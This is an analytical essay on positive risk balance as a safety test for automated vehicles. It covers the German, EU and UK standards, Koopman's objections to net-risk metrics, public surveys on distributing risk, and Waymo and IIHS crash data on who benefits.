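# Positive risk balance and the redistribution of risk by autonomous systems

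## Positive risk balance as a test for automated vehicles, 2017 to 2022

An automated vehicle is a car, truck or shuttle that a computer drives for all or part of a journey. Regulators and manufacturers have to decide when such a vehicle is safe enough for public roads. The usual standard, called positive risk balance, is that it should cause less harm in total than comparable human driving. Because the total covers everyone on the road, a vehicle can meet this standard regardless of how the remaining harm is distributed among them.

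In *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (2021), Noah Goodall of the Virginia Transportation Research Council illustrated the difficulty with an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Net risk, the expected harm added up over everyone affected, falls by 900 deaths. But pedestrians suffer a risk transfer, which is a rise in risk for an identifiable group, whether or not net risk falls. Goodall thought such a vehicle "may not be acceptable" because one class of road user should not gain at the expense of another.

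His numbers are invented, but his data on buses show a milder version of the same pattern. In the United States between 2008 and 2017, bus passengers suffered about 5 injuries per 100 million passenger-miles, compared with about 30 for people in cars. Buses injured people outside the vehicle at nearly twice the rate of cars, 70 compared with 36 per 100 million vehicle-miles. Part of the reason is that buses run slowly through dense cities. Per hour of driving, they injure fewer people outside the vehicle than cars do, so whether buses appear to shift risk onto others can depend on whether injuries are counted per mile or per hour.

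### The German rules of 2017

The test comes from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the federal transport minister appointed in 2016. The former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio chaired the commission, whose members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car-industry executives, consumer representatives and an auxiliary bishop. It issued twenty rules. Under rule 2, licensing an automated system is justifiable only if it promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission also called "a positive balance of risks". Under rule 3, the residual risk that engineers cannot remove does not bar introducing the technology "if the balance of risks is fundamentally positive".

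The surrounding text makes it hard to read these two passages as a pure test of totals, though they look like one on their own. Rule 2 opens by ranking the protection of individuals above "all other utilitarian considerations". Rule 5 calls for defensive driving that poses "as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users", meaning people without a vehicle body to protect them, such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Under rule 9, the parties who generate mobility risks "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

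Rule 9 probably doesn't settle Goodall's case. It concerns unavoidable accidents, in which the software in effect chooses whom to hit, and it forbids offsetting one victim against another at that moment. A vehicle that is worse at detecting pedestrians than cars makes no such choice, so a hundred more pedestrians could die without any breach of the rule, at least on a narrow reading.

In its commentary, the commission came closer to the statistical question, arguing that programming to minimise the number of victims could be legitimate if it reduces the risk "to every single road user in equal measure". It reasoned that nobody knows before a crash who the victims will be, so even the person who later dies had an interest in the policy beforehand. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. The argument depends heavily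 on the risk falling "in equal measure". Someone who goes nearly everywhere on foot can tell in advance that Goodall's vehicle would leave them worse off, and so had no such interest in its introduction.

Rule 2 makes a fall in harm a necessary condition for a licence. In the key findings that circulated with the report, it became a sufficient condition for a duty to automate. Those findings, reproduced in *Germany releases report on the ethics of automated and connected driving* by the Australian transport research centre iMOVE, call automated driving "an ethical imperative if the systems cause fewer accidents than human drivers". The commission was more careful in rule 6, writing only that introducing the technology "may be" ethically mandated. It also left open how much safer than a human driver a system would have to be before society accepted it.

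The German car industry in particular adopted positive risk balance as its guide to acceptable safety, according to *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024). Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, consider the test necessary but not sufficient.

### How the calculation works

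At its simplest the test compares two rates. Count the harmful events (crashes, injuries or deaths), divide by the miles driven, and do the same for human drivers. The vehicle passes if

harm per mile, automated < harm per mile, human baseline

where the human baseline is the crash rate of the human drivers with whom one compares it. Each side is a sum over car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and everyone else. A large fall in one term can therefore outweigh a rise in another, which is all that happens in Goodall's example.

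Whether an automated vehicle passes the test depends partly on which drivers form the baseline. National crash rates include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a vehicle that matches the average is, as Goodall put it, statistically "somewhere between drunk and sober". He estimated the effect from a study that recorded more than 3,500 American drivers in their own cars. Sober, rested, attentive and cautious driving made up about 18.7 per cent of the sampled driving but 12.3 per cent of the crashes. Drivers as a whole therefore crash about one and a half times as often as careful ones, or 20.2 times per million miles against 13.5. These rates include minor bumps that nobody reports to the police. An automated vehicle with 17 crashes per million miles would pass if compared with the average driver but fail if compared with the careful one.

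The type of road matters even more. Koopman and Widen cite Pennsylvania, where the fatality rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road, the state's highways outside the Interstate system, than on the safest, the Pennsylvania Turnpike. An automated vehicle that drove only on the Turnpike, exactly as safely as the people around it, would look about five times safer than a baseline from those other highways. Respondents in one Chinese survey wanted about that margin before they would tolerate automated vehicles at all, so an unmatched baseline can make a vehicle appear to meet their demand when it is no safer than human drivers on the same road.

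Goodall's *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examined a claim that cars with a higher level of automation crashed 43 per cent less often than cars with a lower one. People used the more automated mode more on freeways, where crashes are rarer, and controlling for this reduced the difference to 10 per cent. Researchers have since begun to build baselines by road type. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, which the robotaxi company Waymo published, estimates human crash rates for freeways as well as surface streets.

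Weather and vehicle age need the same treatment. Koopman and Widen give the example of comparing a new automated car on empty city streets in fair weather with the average American driver, whose car is twelve years old and who also drives at twilight, in snow and on bad secondary roads. These differences would make almost any computer driver look safer than it is.

Vehicle equipment leads to a subtler error, called risk subsidy. A new automated car may have automatic emergency braking, which most of the older human-driven fleet lacks. The braking may prevent so many crashes that the car passes the test by beating the fleet average, even though it is more dangerous with the computer driving than the same car would be with a human driving.

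### Why deaths take so many more miles than injuries

Even with a perfect baseline, deaths are so rare that a comparison requires a very long driving record. Koopman and Widen used an American rate, from 2022 data, of about one death per 74 million miles, and gave a rate for the United Kingdom of one per 192 million. If an automated fleet is exactly as dangerous as American drivers and deaths occur independently, the probability that it covers m miles without a death is e^(−m/74 million), which falls to 5 per cent at about 222 million miles. A company would therefore need to record about 222 million miles without a death before it could say with 95 per cent confidence that its vehicles were no worse than the drivers they replace.

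Goodall calculated that 222,400 crash-free miles would be enough to match his careful driver on crashes of every severity, roughly a thousandth of the distance needed for deaths. The distance for injuries falls somewhere between. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies were each claiming perhaps one to three million miles, which could support a statement about minor crashes but almost nothing about deaths. Researchers could try to predict deaths from less severe crashes, but nobody yet knew how accurate such predictions would be for computer drivers.

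The assumption that crashes are independent is also less reliable for software than for human drivers, because every car in a fleet runs the same driving software. A faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes within a few days, and a long clean record before the update would have been of little use in predicting them.

### BMW's development method

Rule 2 applies at licensing, before a vehicle has any record on the road. Researchers at BMW tried to turn it into a method engineers could use from early design until after sale. They looked for a model in aviation, railways and medical devices, and chose the European procedure for weighing the benefits and risks of medicines, where regulators also have to decide on limited evidence. The manufacturer sets out the problem, objectives, alternatives, consequences, trade-offs and uncertainty. The authority judges how much risk to tolerate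 and whether the decision is consistent with earlier ones.

To set a safety target, the researchers calculated the average distance between collisions, the inverse of a crash rate, for people driving on German motorways. For fatal collisions, this distance varied between 591 and 782 million kilometres from year to year, so they proposed averaging over five years and setting the target two standard deviations above the average, with a further safety factor for uncertainty in the design. They counted collisions regardless of fault, and included some that happen outside the conditions in which the system can drive. For example, a system limited to 130 km/h is credited with avoiding crashes at 180 km/h, because the car cannot reach that speed while the system is in use.

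Engineers then divide the target among driving situations, giving a lane change, for example, its own maximum crash rate. They check the design against these limits in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads. The final assessment relies mostly on simulation. The researchers illustrated why with a hypothetical fleet of 5,000 new cars a year, each driving 5,000 kilometres a year on the motorway under computer control. At the human crash rate, five years of sales would produce about 280 collisions, 33 of them with injuries. This is limited evidence, and all of it would come after the cars were licensed, so monitoring continues after sale.

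For their worked example, the researchers simulated an illustrative motorway system and found that crashes fell by 31.8 per cent overall, from which they presumed that it would achieve a positive risk balance. The risk of a collision when another car cut in fell by 57.3 per cent. In two other situations, approaching the end of a traffic jam and meeting a pedestrian crossing the carriageway, the collision rate stayed level or rose slightly, although the collisions with pedestrians became less severe. Pedestrians are rare on motorways, and the example was meant only to demonstrate the method. But the method's last step weights each situation by its frequency in the national statistics and adds the results together, so a worse outcome for pedestrians would not, at that step, have stopped the system from passing.

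### Conditions on distribution, 2020 and 2022

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report to the European Commission by an independent group of fourteen experts, kept the German requirement as a minimum and added a condition it lacked. Under Recommendation 1, "no category of road user", such as pedestrians, cyclists, motorbike users or vehicle passengers, "should end up being more at risk of harm" than under the human benchmark. The group did not accept lower emissions or less congestion as compensation for an increase in physical harm. It also wanted the comparison with human driving to use the same weather, road type and safety features, which would rule out most risk subsidies.

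The newer European test is strictly stronger than the German one. If no category is worse off and at least one is better off, total harm must have fallen. But total harm can also fall while a category becomes worse off, which is why Goodall's vehicle passes the German test and fails the European one.

Reaching the same confidence for a group that accounts for a tenth of all road deaths takes ten times the mileage, or 2.2 billion miles instead of 222 million. Recommendation 1 also applies to "each new model or update" rather than to a company's whole fleet, so on a strict reading every significant software change restarts the count. The experts knew that conclusive statistics on injuries and deaths might take decades, and they recommended collecting data in the meantime on near-collisions and on single functions, such as recognising traffic lights. For the smaller groups, the condition therefore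 works more as a standard for design and monitoring than as a statistical test before launch.

Recommendation 5, "Redress inequalities in vulnerability among road users", is more ambitious, and Bonnefon and colleagues presented their approach to risk distribution as going beyond the German guidelines. It proposes comparing each group's share of harm with its share of time on the road. If cyclists suffer far more than their share, and cars are involved in many of their deaths, policymakers may require manufacturers to show how their vehicles will lower the ratio, for example by slowing near cyclists or giving them more room. The measure must not raise the total harm to any other category of road user above its current level. The experts saw this as correcting an inequality that partly results from the way people drive now, and denied that it places a higher value on a cyclist's life.

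Britain reached a similar position through public consultation. The government had asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission to review the law on self-driving vehicles, and they published *Automated Vehicles* in 2022. Everyone they consulted agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers, but disagreed about how much safer. Some thought a small improvement was enough, since it would save lives immediately and the technology would get better with use. Others wanted a large improvement, arguing that the public treats dangerous human driving as a crime and would not tolerate it from a machine. The commissions called the choice "a political question, best taken by ministers", and recommended that the transport secretary publish a safety standard.

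The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission limited ministers' discretion in setting the safety standard. "As a minimum", automated vehicles should cause fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers in Britain, and the standard should also require that they "do not cause greater risks" to identifiable groups of road users. These groups are broader than the European categories, which are based on how people travel. Respondents had worried about pedestrians and cyclists, but particularly about disadvantage based on disability, race or sex. The commissions therefore expected a company seeking authorisation to submit an equality impact assessment and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

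## Koopman's case against judging safety by net risk, 2020 to 2026

Koopman gradually reached a position close to that of the European and British advisers, then went further. By 2026 he rejected the idea that anyone can establish a vehicle's safety with a single number, however weighted.

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) still accepted positive risk balance as the goal and asked how a company could responsibly launch before it had driven enough miles to show that it had met that goal. They proposed combining as much testing as practicable with rigorous engineering, a strong safety culture and close monitoring after launch, including of near misses. They mention the distribution of risk only in a parenthesis, which lists "whether vulnerable road users are put at increased risk" among several things to consider when setting the target.

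Four years later, in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics*, Koopman and Widen made risk transfer a separate criterion. They wanted manufacturers to minimise it everywhere and to allow no net transfer onto disadvantaged or vulnerable groups, even if this "arguably limits the potential safety benefit of the technology". In their view, a company also transfers risk from future people to present ones when it exposes today's road users to extra danger in the hope of learning enough to protect later ones.

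Koopman and Widen (2024) then proposed new safety definitions in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. ISO 26262, an international safety standard for road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In practice, carmakers work through the hazards one at a time and treat the vehicle as safe once none of them poses an unreasonable risk. This process can miss a shift of deaths from drivers to pedestrians, because the shift is a pattern across many crashes and may not belong to any one hazard. Koopman and Widen widened the definition of risk to include patterns of losses. They defined a safety constraint as a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or another aspect of the system, and called a system acceptable only if a safety case shows that it meets every constraint. Positive risk balance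 is then one constraint among several, and a good result on it cannot make up for failing another.

In a 2026 essay, *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman added the idea of a risk hot spot, a pattern of incidents that share a feature, such as a type of victim or of driving error. In his deliberately extreme example, every car in the United States becomes automated and yearly road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on marked school crossings, hit by a speeding vehicle that has just run a red light. He guesses that news of the children's deaths would overshadow the 30,000 lives saved. He is probably right, but the example mixes two grounds for outrage, because the vehicles break the law and far more children die than do now. Only the rise in children's deaths is a risk transfer. In an earlier hypothetical from Koopman and Widen,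 pedestrian deaths fall by 90 per cent, but every remaining one happens because a vehicle rolled through a stop sign. This is also a hot spot, but pedestrians are much safer than before, so an objection to it has to rest on negligence.

Koopman would require autonomous vehicles to avoid risk transfer and achieve positive risk balance. They would have to drive defensively as well as a competent commercial driver does, obey road rules unless circumstances justify an exception, and avoid behaviour for which a human driver could lose their licence. They would also have to conform to industry safety standards, have no unresolved defects of the kind that lead to recalls, and not increase the risk of the transport system as a whole.

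Koopman's constraint on risk transfer has varied in strictness. On a slide from his May 2024 talk, *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles*, he wrote "Avoid increasing any group's risk" and called for extra effort to lower the risk to vulnerable groups. In the 2026 essay, he rules out only a "substantive" increase and does not say how large that is.

### Total harm and harm to each group

Koopman's clearest hypothetical is in *Redefining Safety*, where he and Widen imagine that total road deaths halve while pedestrian deaths double. In rounded American figures, total deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 20,000. Pedestrian deaths rise from 7,500 to 15,000, so deaths among everyone else must fall from 32,500 to 5,000. Pedestrians' share of deaths rises from about a fifth to three quarters.

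To state the two tests exactly, divide everyone on the road into groups so that each person belongs to exactly one. Let H_g be the yearly harm to group g under human driving and A_g the harm to the same group with automated vehicles. Positive risk balance requires that total harm falls:

Σ A_g < Σ H_g

The constraint against risk transfer, in its strict form, requires that harm rises for no group:

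A_g ≤ H_g for every g

The example satisfies the condition on totals, since 20,000 is less than 40,000, but violates the condition on groups, since 15,000 is more than 7,500. As with the German and European tests, meeting the first condition does not guarantee meeting the second. If A_g ≤ H_g holds for every group, however, the total cannot rise, because summing the inequalities gives Σ A_g ≤ Σ H_g.

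This proof works only if the groups cover everyone and do not overlap, but Koopman and Widen list both children and pedestrians, and some pedestrians are children. Suppose that 100 fewer child pedestrians die, but 100 more adult pedestrians and 100 more child passengers do, with no change for adult passengers. Deaths among children and deaths among pedestrians are both unchanged, but total deaths rise by 100. Allowing small increases in each group would also let the total rise. Koopman therefore has good reason to keep positive risk balance as a separate constraint.

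Koopman also rejects weighted totals, such as counting a pedestrian's death as two or three times as bad as an occupant's, because they still let one group's safety gains offset another's losses. In the example, deaths fall by 27,500 among other road users but rise by 7,500 among pedestrians. The vehicles would therefore pass even if a pedestrian's death counted three times as much as any other, and would fail only if it counted more than about 3.7 times as much. He prefers what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means setting a threshold for each requirement and accepting any design that meets them all.

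Both conditions also depend on whether harm is measured per mile driven or per year. Suppose automated vehicles are 40 per cent less dangerous to pedestrians per mile, but are so cheap and convenient that vehicle miles double. If people walk as much as before, and the danger to them grows in proportion to traffic, their yearly risk rises by 20 per cent (0.6 × 2 = 1.2). The risk per mile would have to fall by half to keep their yearly risk unchanged.

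Koopman therefore wants regulators to consider harm per person as well as per mile, and he expects cheaper travel to increase driving. A reader of the essay objected that the extra trips benefit the people who take them, and that society already accepts some deaths in return for mobility. For example, nobody proposes a strictly enforced limit of 40 miles an hour on interstate highways. This is a fair objection to a rule about total harm, but it is a weaker reply to the pedestrians in this example, because other people take most of the extra trips.

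### What the public will reject and what is wrong

Koopman makes two claims about outcomes like these. The one he defends much more fully is a prediction that the public will reject them. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) wrote that hot spots, including risk transfer, matter for "real-world acceptance". Replying to a reader of his newsletter, he said that people would end up comparing robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time because "this is what society will demand in practice", not because it is best on utilitarian grounds.

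He may be right, but the evidence is thin and people inside the industry expect otherwise. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman called a first death that is clearly the vehicle's fault an existential risk to Waymo. The Daily Dot reported that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, believes the public will accept a robotaxi death when it comes. Both were talking about the reaction to a single death, so their views are weak evidence of how people would respond to a slow rise in pedestrian deaths that shows up only in annual statistics.

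Even a correct prediction would not show that the outcome is wrong, because the public sometimes rejects things that would benefit it. Koopman plainly thinks it is wrong. He calls the objections legitimate and asks how pedestrians would feel if affluent robotaxi riders faced no risk while the risk to pedestrians tripled. But he does not develop an argument for why their complaint should outweigh the lives saved.

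Goodall (2016) makes a better argument in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*. In his example, taken from a Google patent, an automated car in the middle lane has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To minimise expected harm, it moves away from the truck, because a crash with the small car would be less severe. Over millions of miles, the occupants of small cars end up with slightly more crashes than truck drivers. Goodall objects that this transfers risk from one party to another "without anyone's consent". The same reasoning can lead a car to keep a longer distance behind heavy vehicles, because they do more damage in a crash. More of the remaining crashes then involve small, cheap cars and perhaps poorer owners.

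Goodall drew on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who distinguishes three roles in any decision about risk: those exposed to it, those who benefit and those who decide. Hansson's seven questions include how far the exposed people benefit, whether they had a say, whether they have the relevant information, and whether the decision-maker profits from other people's exposure. A passenger in a robotaxi runs a risk, but gets a ride for it and chose to get in. In the example with the doubled deaths, someone who only walks runs a higher risk, gets no ride, and had no part in the decision, which a company made and profits from. The 27,500 lives saved are a benefit, but the totals don't show that the person who only walks bears more risk without sharing in that benefit.

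Lack of consent is not a sufficient objection by itself, because nobody consents individually to human drivers either, and a rule requiring such consent would ban cars. *How does the method change what we measure*, a study of traffic dilemmas, also points out that anyone who takes part in traffic accepts a certain level of risk. The argument is stronger as a claim about increases in risk. Pedestrians may have accepted the present danger in some loose sense, but that does not mean they have accepted twice as much for someone else's convenience. Goodall thought the public might accept the lane-shifting car if its makers were open about how it distributes risk and could justify that distribution.

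### Krügel and Uhl's experiment

Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed 1,807 people in Germany in December 2021 on how they would distribute risk between road users. The sample was representative by age, gender and federal state. Each participant saw one picture of a self-driving car between two other road users and could slide it left or right in 99 steps. The middle position made a collision least likely. Moving the car towards one side made a collision on that side more likely, at an increasing rate, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The researchers varied the number of people in the neighbouring cars from one to five, sometimes replaced one car with a cyclist, and told some participants that they were themselves riding in the self-driving car.

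Participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people and towards the one with fewer, rather than simply minimising collisions. They moved it further when the difference was larger. On the fitted trend, going from equal numbers to five people in one vehicle and one in the other shifted an empty self-driving car by about nine of the 99 steps. Those who imagined themselves on board behaved much the same, although leaving the middle raised their own chance of dying. In a follow-up, 99 of 108 people correctly identified the middle as the safest place for the self-driving car, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the result.

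A cyclist got slightly more room than a motorist travelling alone, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual level. Krügel and Uhl's earlier preprint, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2022), reported a significant difference when the car on the other side held four or five people. Because every crash was fatal, the cyclist's greater fragility cannot explain the difference. Krügel and Uhl suggested that cyclists might deserve a bonus because they impose less risk on others.

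These results count somewhat against Koopman's argument. Participants knowingly raised the risk to a person travelling alone in order to protect a larger number, which is the choice that lowers net risk. But people who travel alone are not a lasting group, since someone who drives alone on Monday may have a full car on Saturday. Krügel and Uhl did not ask participants whether pedestrians as a group should die more often so that riders die less often. The choices were also hypothetical, and Krügel and Uhl recommend repeating the study with money at stake.

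They also suggest that software trained on the judgments of a representative sample could replace the missing consent. That seems hasty, because a majority of car users could approve a policy that harms people who mostly walk, without those people's consent.

### Replies to the critique

The most serious reply is that delaying automated vehicles leads to more deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who compared 500 possible futures. In one, automated vehicles that were 10 per cent safer than the average driver went on sale in the United States in 2020, improved with use and saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators waited until 2040 for nearly perfect vehicles, which saved 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 futures.

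In May 2026, doctors made a version of the case for autonomous vehicles in an open letter that cited falls in serious-injury crashes and in crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, according to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026). If those falls are real and hold per person as well as per mile, Koopman's constraint on risk transfer gives no reason for delay. The constraint conflicts with judging safety by net risk only when total risk falls but some group's risk rises.

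Koopman and Widen reply that nobody can verify a 10 per cent reduction in deaths at launch, that early deployment risks present lives in the hope of saving future ones, and that people will not forgive a pattern of deaths that the company could have prevented at reasonable cost. Kalra partly concedes the last point. She told RAND that a backlash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life, and that the right threshold probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

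None of this helps if the improvement is certain and the public is calm. In the worked example, keeping human drivers for another year while engineers fix the problem saves 7,500 pedestrians but leads to 27,500 more deaths among other people. Koopman accepts that his approach may at first save "not-quite-as-many lives". He does not say how many lost lives would be too many. Under his definition of a constraint, no number would be, which is hard to believe if the increase in pedestrian deaths is small and the number of other lives saved is enormous.

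Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the German commission, defends judging safety by total casualties with the commission's argument that nobody knows the victims in advance. Germany's constitutional court has ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner to save a larger number of people on the ground. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, Lütge says that the airliner carries real, identifiable people, whereas general programming to reduce casualties singles out nobody. He was discussing unavoidable collisions, but the point extends naturally to statistical risk. Koopman has no direct answer to this argument, but it has the same weakness as the commission's comparison with vaccination, because people who mostly walk know in advance that the extra risk will fall on them.

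How much this matters depends on how separate the groups are. Most people both walk and ride, and in the worked example the risk of death would halve for someone with an average mix, which gives them reason to agree to the change in advance. If the changes apply evenly within each group, anyone who now gets less than about 46 per cent of their road risk from walking would be safer overall (the average is about 19 per cent). Koopman's contrast between affluent riders and poorer pedestrians is meant to counter this argument, and it does so to the extent that people who mostly walk cannot afford to ride. He leaves open how many people are in that position.

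The constraint also starts from the current distribution of deaths, which is hardly fair. Pedestrians die in large numbers from a danger they do little to create. Koopman's request for extra effort on behalf of vulnerable groups partly addresses this, and Koopman and Widen cite the European recommendation to redress existing inequalities. But redressing them can require slightly increasing someone else's risk, as when a car gives a cyclist more room by moving closer to a truck. A ban on increasing any group's risk would forbid such a policy if it left truck drivers even slightly worse off overall. The 2026 wording would probably permit it, though Koopman does not explain why today's level of risk should be the baseline for each group.

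With enough groups, one will look worse by chance. Koopman and Widen name ten that might need protection, including road workers, the elderly, people with darker skin and people who wear distinctive ethnic clothing. If a vehicle is exactly as safe as human drivers for all ten, and analysts run an independent test on each at the usual 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. The problem is worse for hot spots, because an investigator can choose the shared feature after seeing the crashes. Koopman's requirement that an increase be "substantive" excludes trivial increases but not large ones that occur by chance in small samples, and he proposes no statistical rule for identifying those.

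Looking for the cause of an increase in risk may work better than measuring its size. In *Redefining Safety*, Koopman and Widen describe a system whose training data contain too few people in yellow clothing, so it may not recognise a construction worker as a person. Engineers can test for that fault directly, without waiting until enough road workers have been hit to measure the increase.

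## What tests and crash records show about who benefits, 2023 to 2026

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had told the public that its cars were safer than human drivers. In October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her and probably injured her further. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), cites this crash and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and says the two were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down automated-driving programmes.

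The Cruise case gives some support to Koopman's prediction that people will judge robotaxis one incident at a time. But Cruise also failed to report the crash fully to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so some of the reaction was to the company's conduct. The case is also not evidence of risk transfer. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough that a reasonable person might have called the police, including two with pedestrians, but they couldn't calculate a rate because Cruise had published too little about its mileage.

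### Tests of pedestrian detectors

In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues tested whether eight pedestrian detectors detect some people less reliably than others. They used 8,311 street images in which they had labelled people by age, gender and skin tone. The share of children missed was 20.14 per cent higher than the share of adults missed. A 2023 version of the paper also reported a 7.52 per cent gap in accuracy between people with lighter and darker skin. The age result is probably firmer, because the researchers had 20,115 labels for age and only 3,513 for skin tone.

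These error rates measure missed detections, not crashes. The researchers tested research models on still camera images. A Waymo robotaxi combines cameras with radar and laser sensors and follows each object over time, so it may miss a child at first but detect them a fraction of a second later, early enough to brake. A missed detection leads to an injury only if it lasts too long and the child is in the car's path. The study gives engineers a good reason to check how well their own systems detect children, but it cannot show that robotaxis hit children more often than human drivers do.

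### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo is the only American robotaxi company that publishes enough mileage for its crashes to be compared with those of human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets, giving more weight to human crash rates in the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and classes a crash as an injury crash if anyone involved was hurt.

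| Type of injury crash | Expected at human rates | Actual | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Rear-end, between vehicles | 169 | 88 | 48% |

On these figures, risk has not moved onto vulnerable road users as a class. There were 24 crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 88 per cent fewer than the 201 expected. All other injury crashes were about 81 per cent below the expected number.

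The expected numbers include an upward correction because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without it, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would be about 63, and the reduction would still be 89 per cent, but the reduction in rear-end crashes would shrink from 48 to about 23 per cent.

Teoh and colleagues provide an independent check using a different method. They read the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of the 736 crashes in their sample, 22 per cent possibly met that standard, including 64 involving driverless Waymos. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas. The reduction ranged from 35 per cent in San Francisco to 76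 per cent in Phoenix, but Waymo drove too few miles in Austin for a useful estimate.

The sample is too small to support conclusions about vulnerable road users. It contains one Waymo crash with a pedestrian, three with cyclists and one with a motorcyclist. At human crash rates, there would have been about four with pedestrians and two or three with each of the other groups. Waymo's estimated crash rate with cyclists was 19 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 62 per cent lower to 269 per cent higher.

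The IIHS human crash rates from Teoh and colleagues are useful because they are far below Waymo's human baseline. For crashes with cyclists, they found a rate of about 0.05 per million miles, while Waymo's baseline implies 0.24. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, the IIHS rates predict about 23 crashes with pedestrians, 14 with cyclists and 14 with motorcyclists. Waymo's actual numbers were lower in every case (7, 9 and 8), though the differences for cyclists and motorcyclists could be due to chance. The IIHS baseline is probably too low for this comparison because it covers whole urban areas, including suburbs where fewer people walk or cycle, and isn't corrected for unreported crashes. But it suggests that the size of the benefit to cyclists and motorcyclists is much less certain than Waymo's percentages imply.

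### People in other cars gain less

Waymo publishes one rate for crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle and another for crashes in which an airbag deployed in the Waymo. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the rate of crashes in which airbags deployed only in other vehicles. Waymo does not publish that rate, and the calculations below are not the company's.

For all locations together, the expected remainder is 1.61 − 1.06 = 0.55 crashes per million miles and the actual remainder is 0.29 − 0.05 = 0.24, which is 56 per cent lower. Airbag deployments in the Waymo itself are 95 per cent lower than expected. However, the two published rates do not cover the same cities, because Waymo gives no figure for its own airbags in Atlanta. In the four cities with both figures, the actual remainder is 65 crashes, compared with about 126 expected, a reduction of 48 per cent. Given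 the random variation in a count of 65, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 34 to 60 per cent.

In Los Angeles the remainder is higher than expected, at 0.28 crashes per million miles instead of 0.23. The fleet had 19 of these crashes, where human drivers would have had about 16. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have 19 or more about one time in five, so the difference is weak evidence that anyone in Los Angeles is worse off.

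The remainder also makes the gap look wider than it is, because it leaves out crashes in which airbags deploy in both vehicles, and Waymo has very few of those. When two human-driven cars collide, either one can be counted as the other car, so over many collisions airbags deploy in the other car as often as in one's own. Human drivers in Waymo's place would have had about 286 crashes with an airbag deployment in their own car, roughly 54 of them involving no other vehicle. That leaves about 230 crashes with another vehicle, so airbags would also have deployed in the other car in about 230 crashes. The actual number is between 65 and 78, a reduction of about two-thirds or more for people in other cars.

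The remaining gap probably exists because a computer can avoid running into other people more easily than it can stop them from running into it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often. The 40 per cent figure is based on 13 crashes and is not statistically significant. Even if the gains are unequal, risk has not been transferred, because people who benefit less are not worse off than before.

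Outsiders now have more trouble checking the airbag figures. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that in June 2025 NHTSA merged the two fields on its crash form that had shown which vehicle's airbag deployed. The form now records only whether any airbag deployed, so identifying the vehicle depends on Waymo's own records.

### Objections to the figures

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, which lowers injury counts without making the driving better. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos were empty, and 25 of those 31 crashes caused only property damage, compared with 18 of 33 when someone was on board. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82 per cent, the same as injury crashes. This is a good answer, and the objection hardly affects the pedestrian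 figures, since an empty car gives pedestrians no protection. But an empty car distributes risk differently, because everyone it could hurt is outside it.

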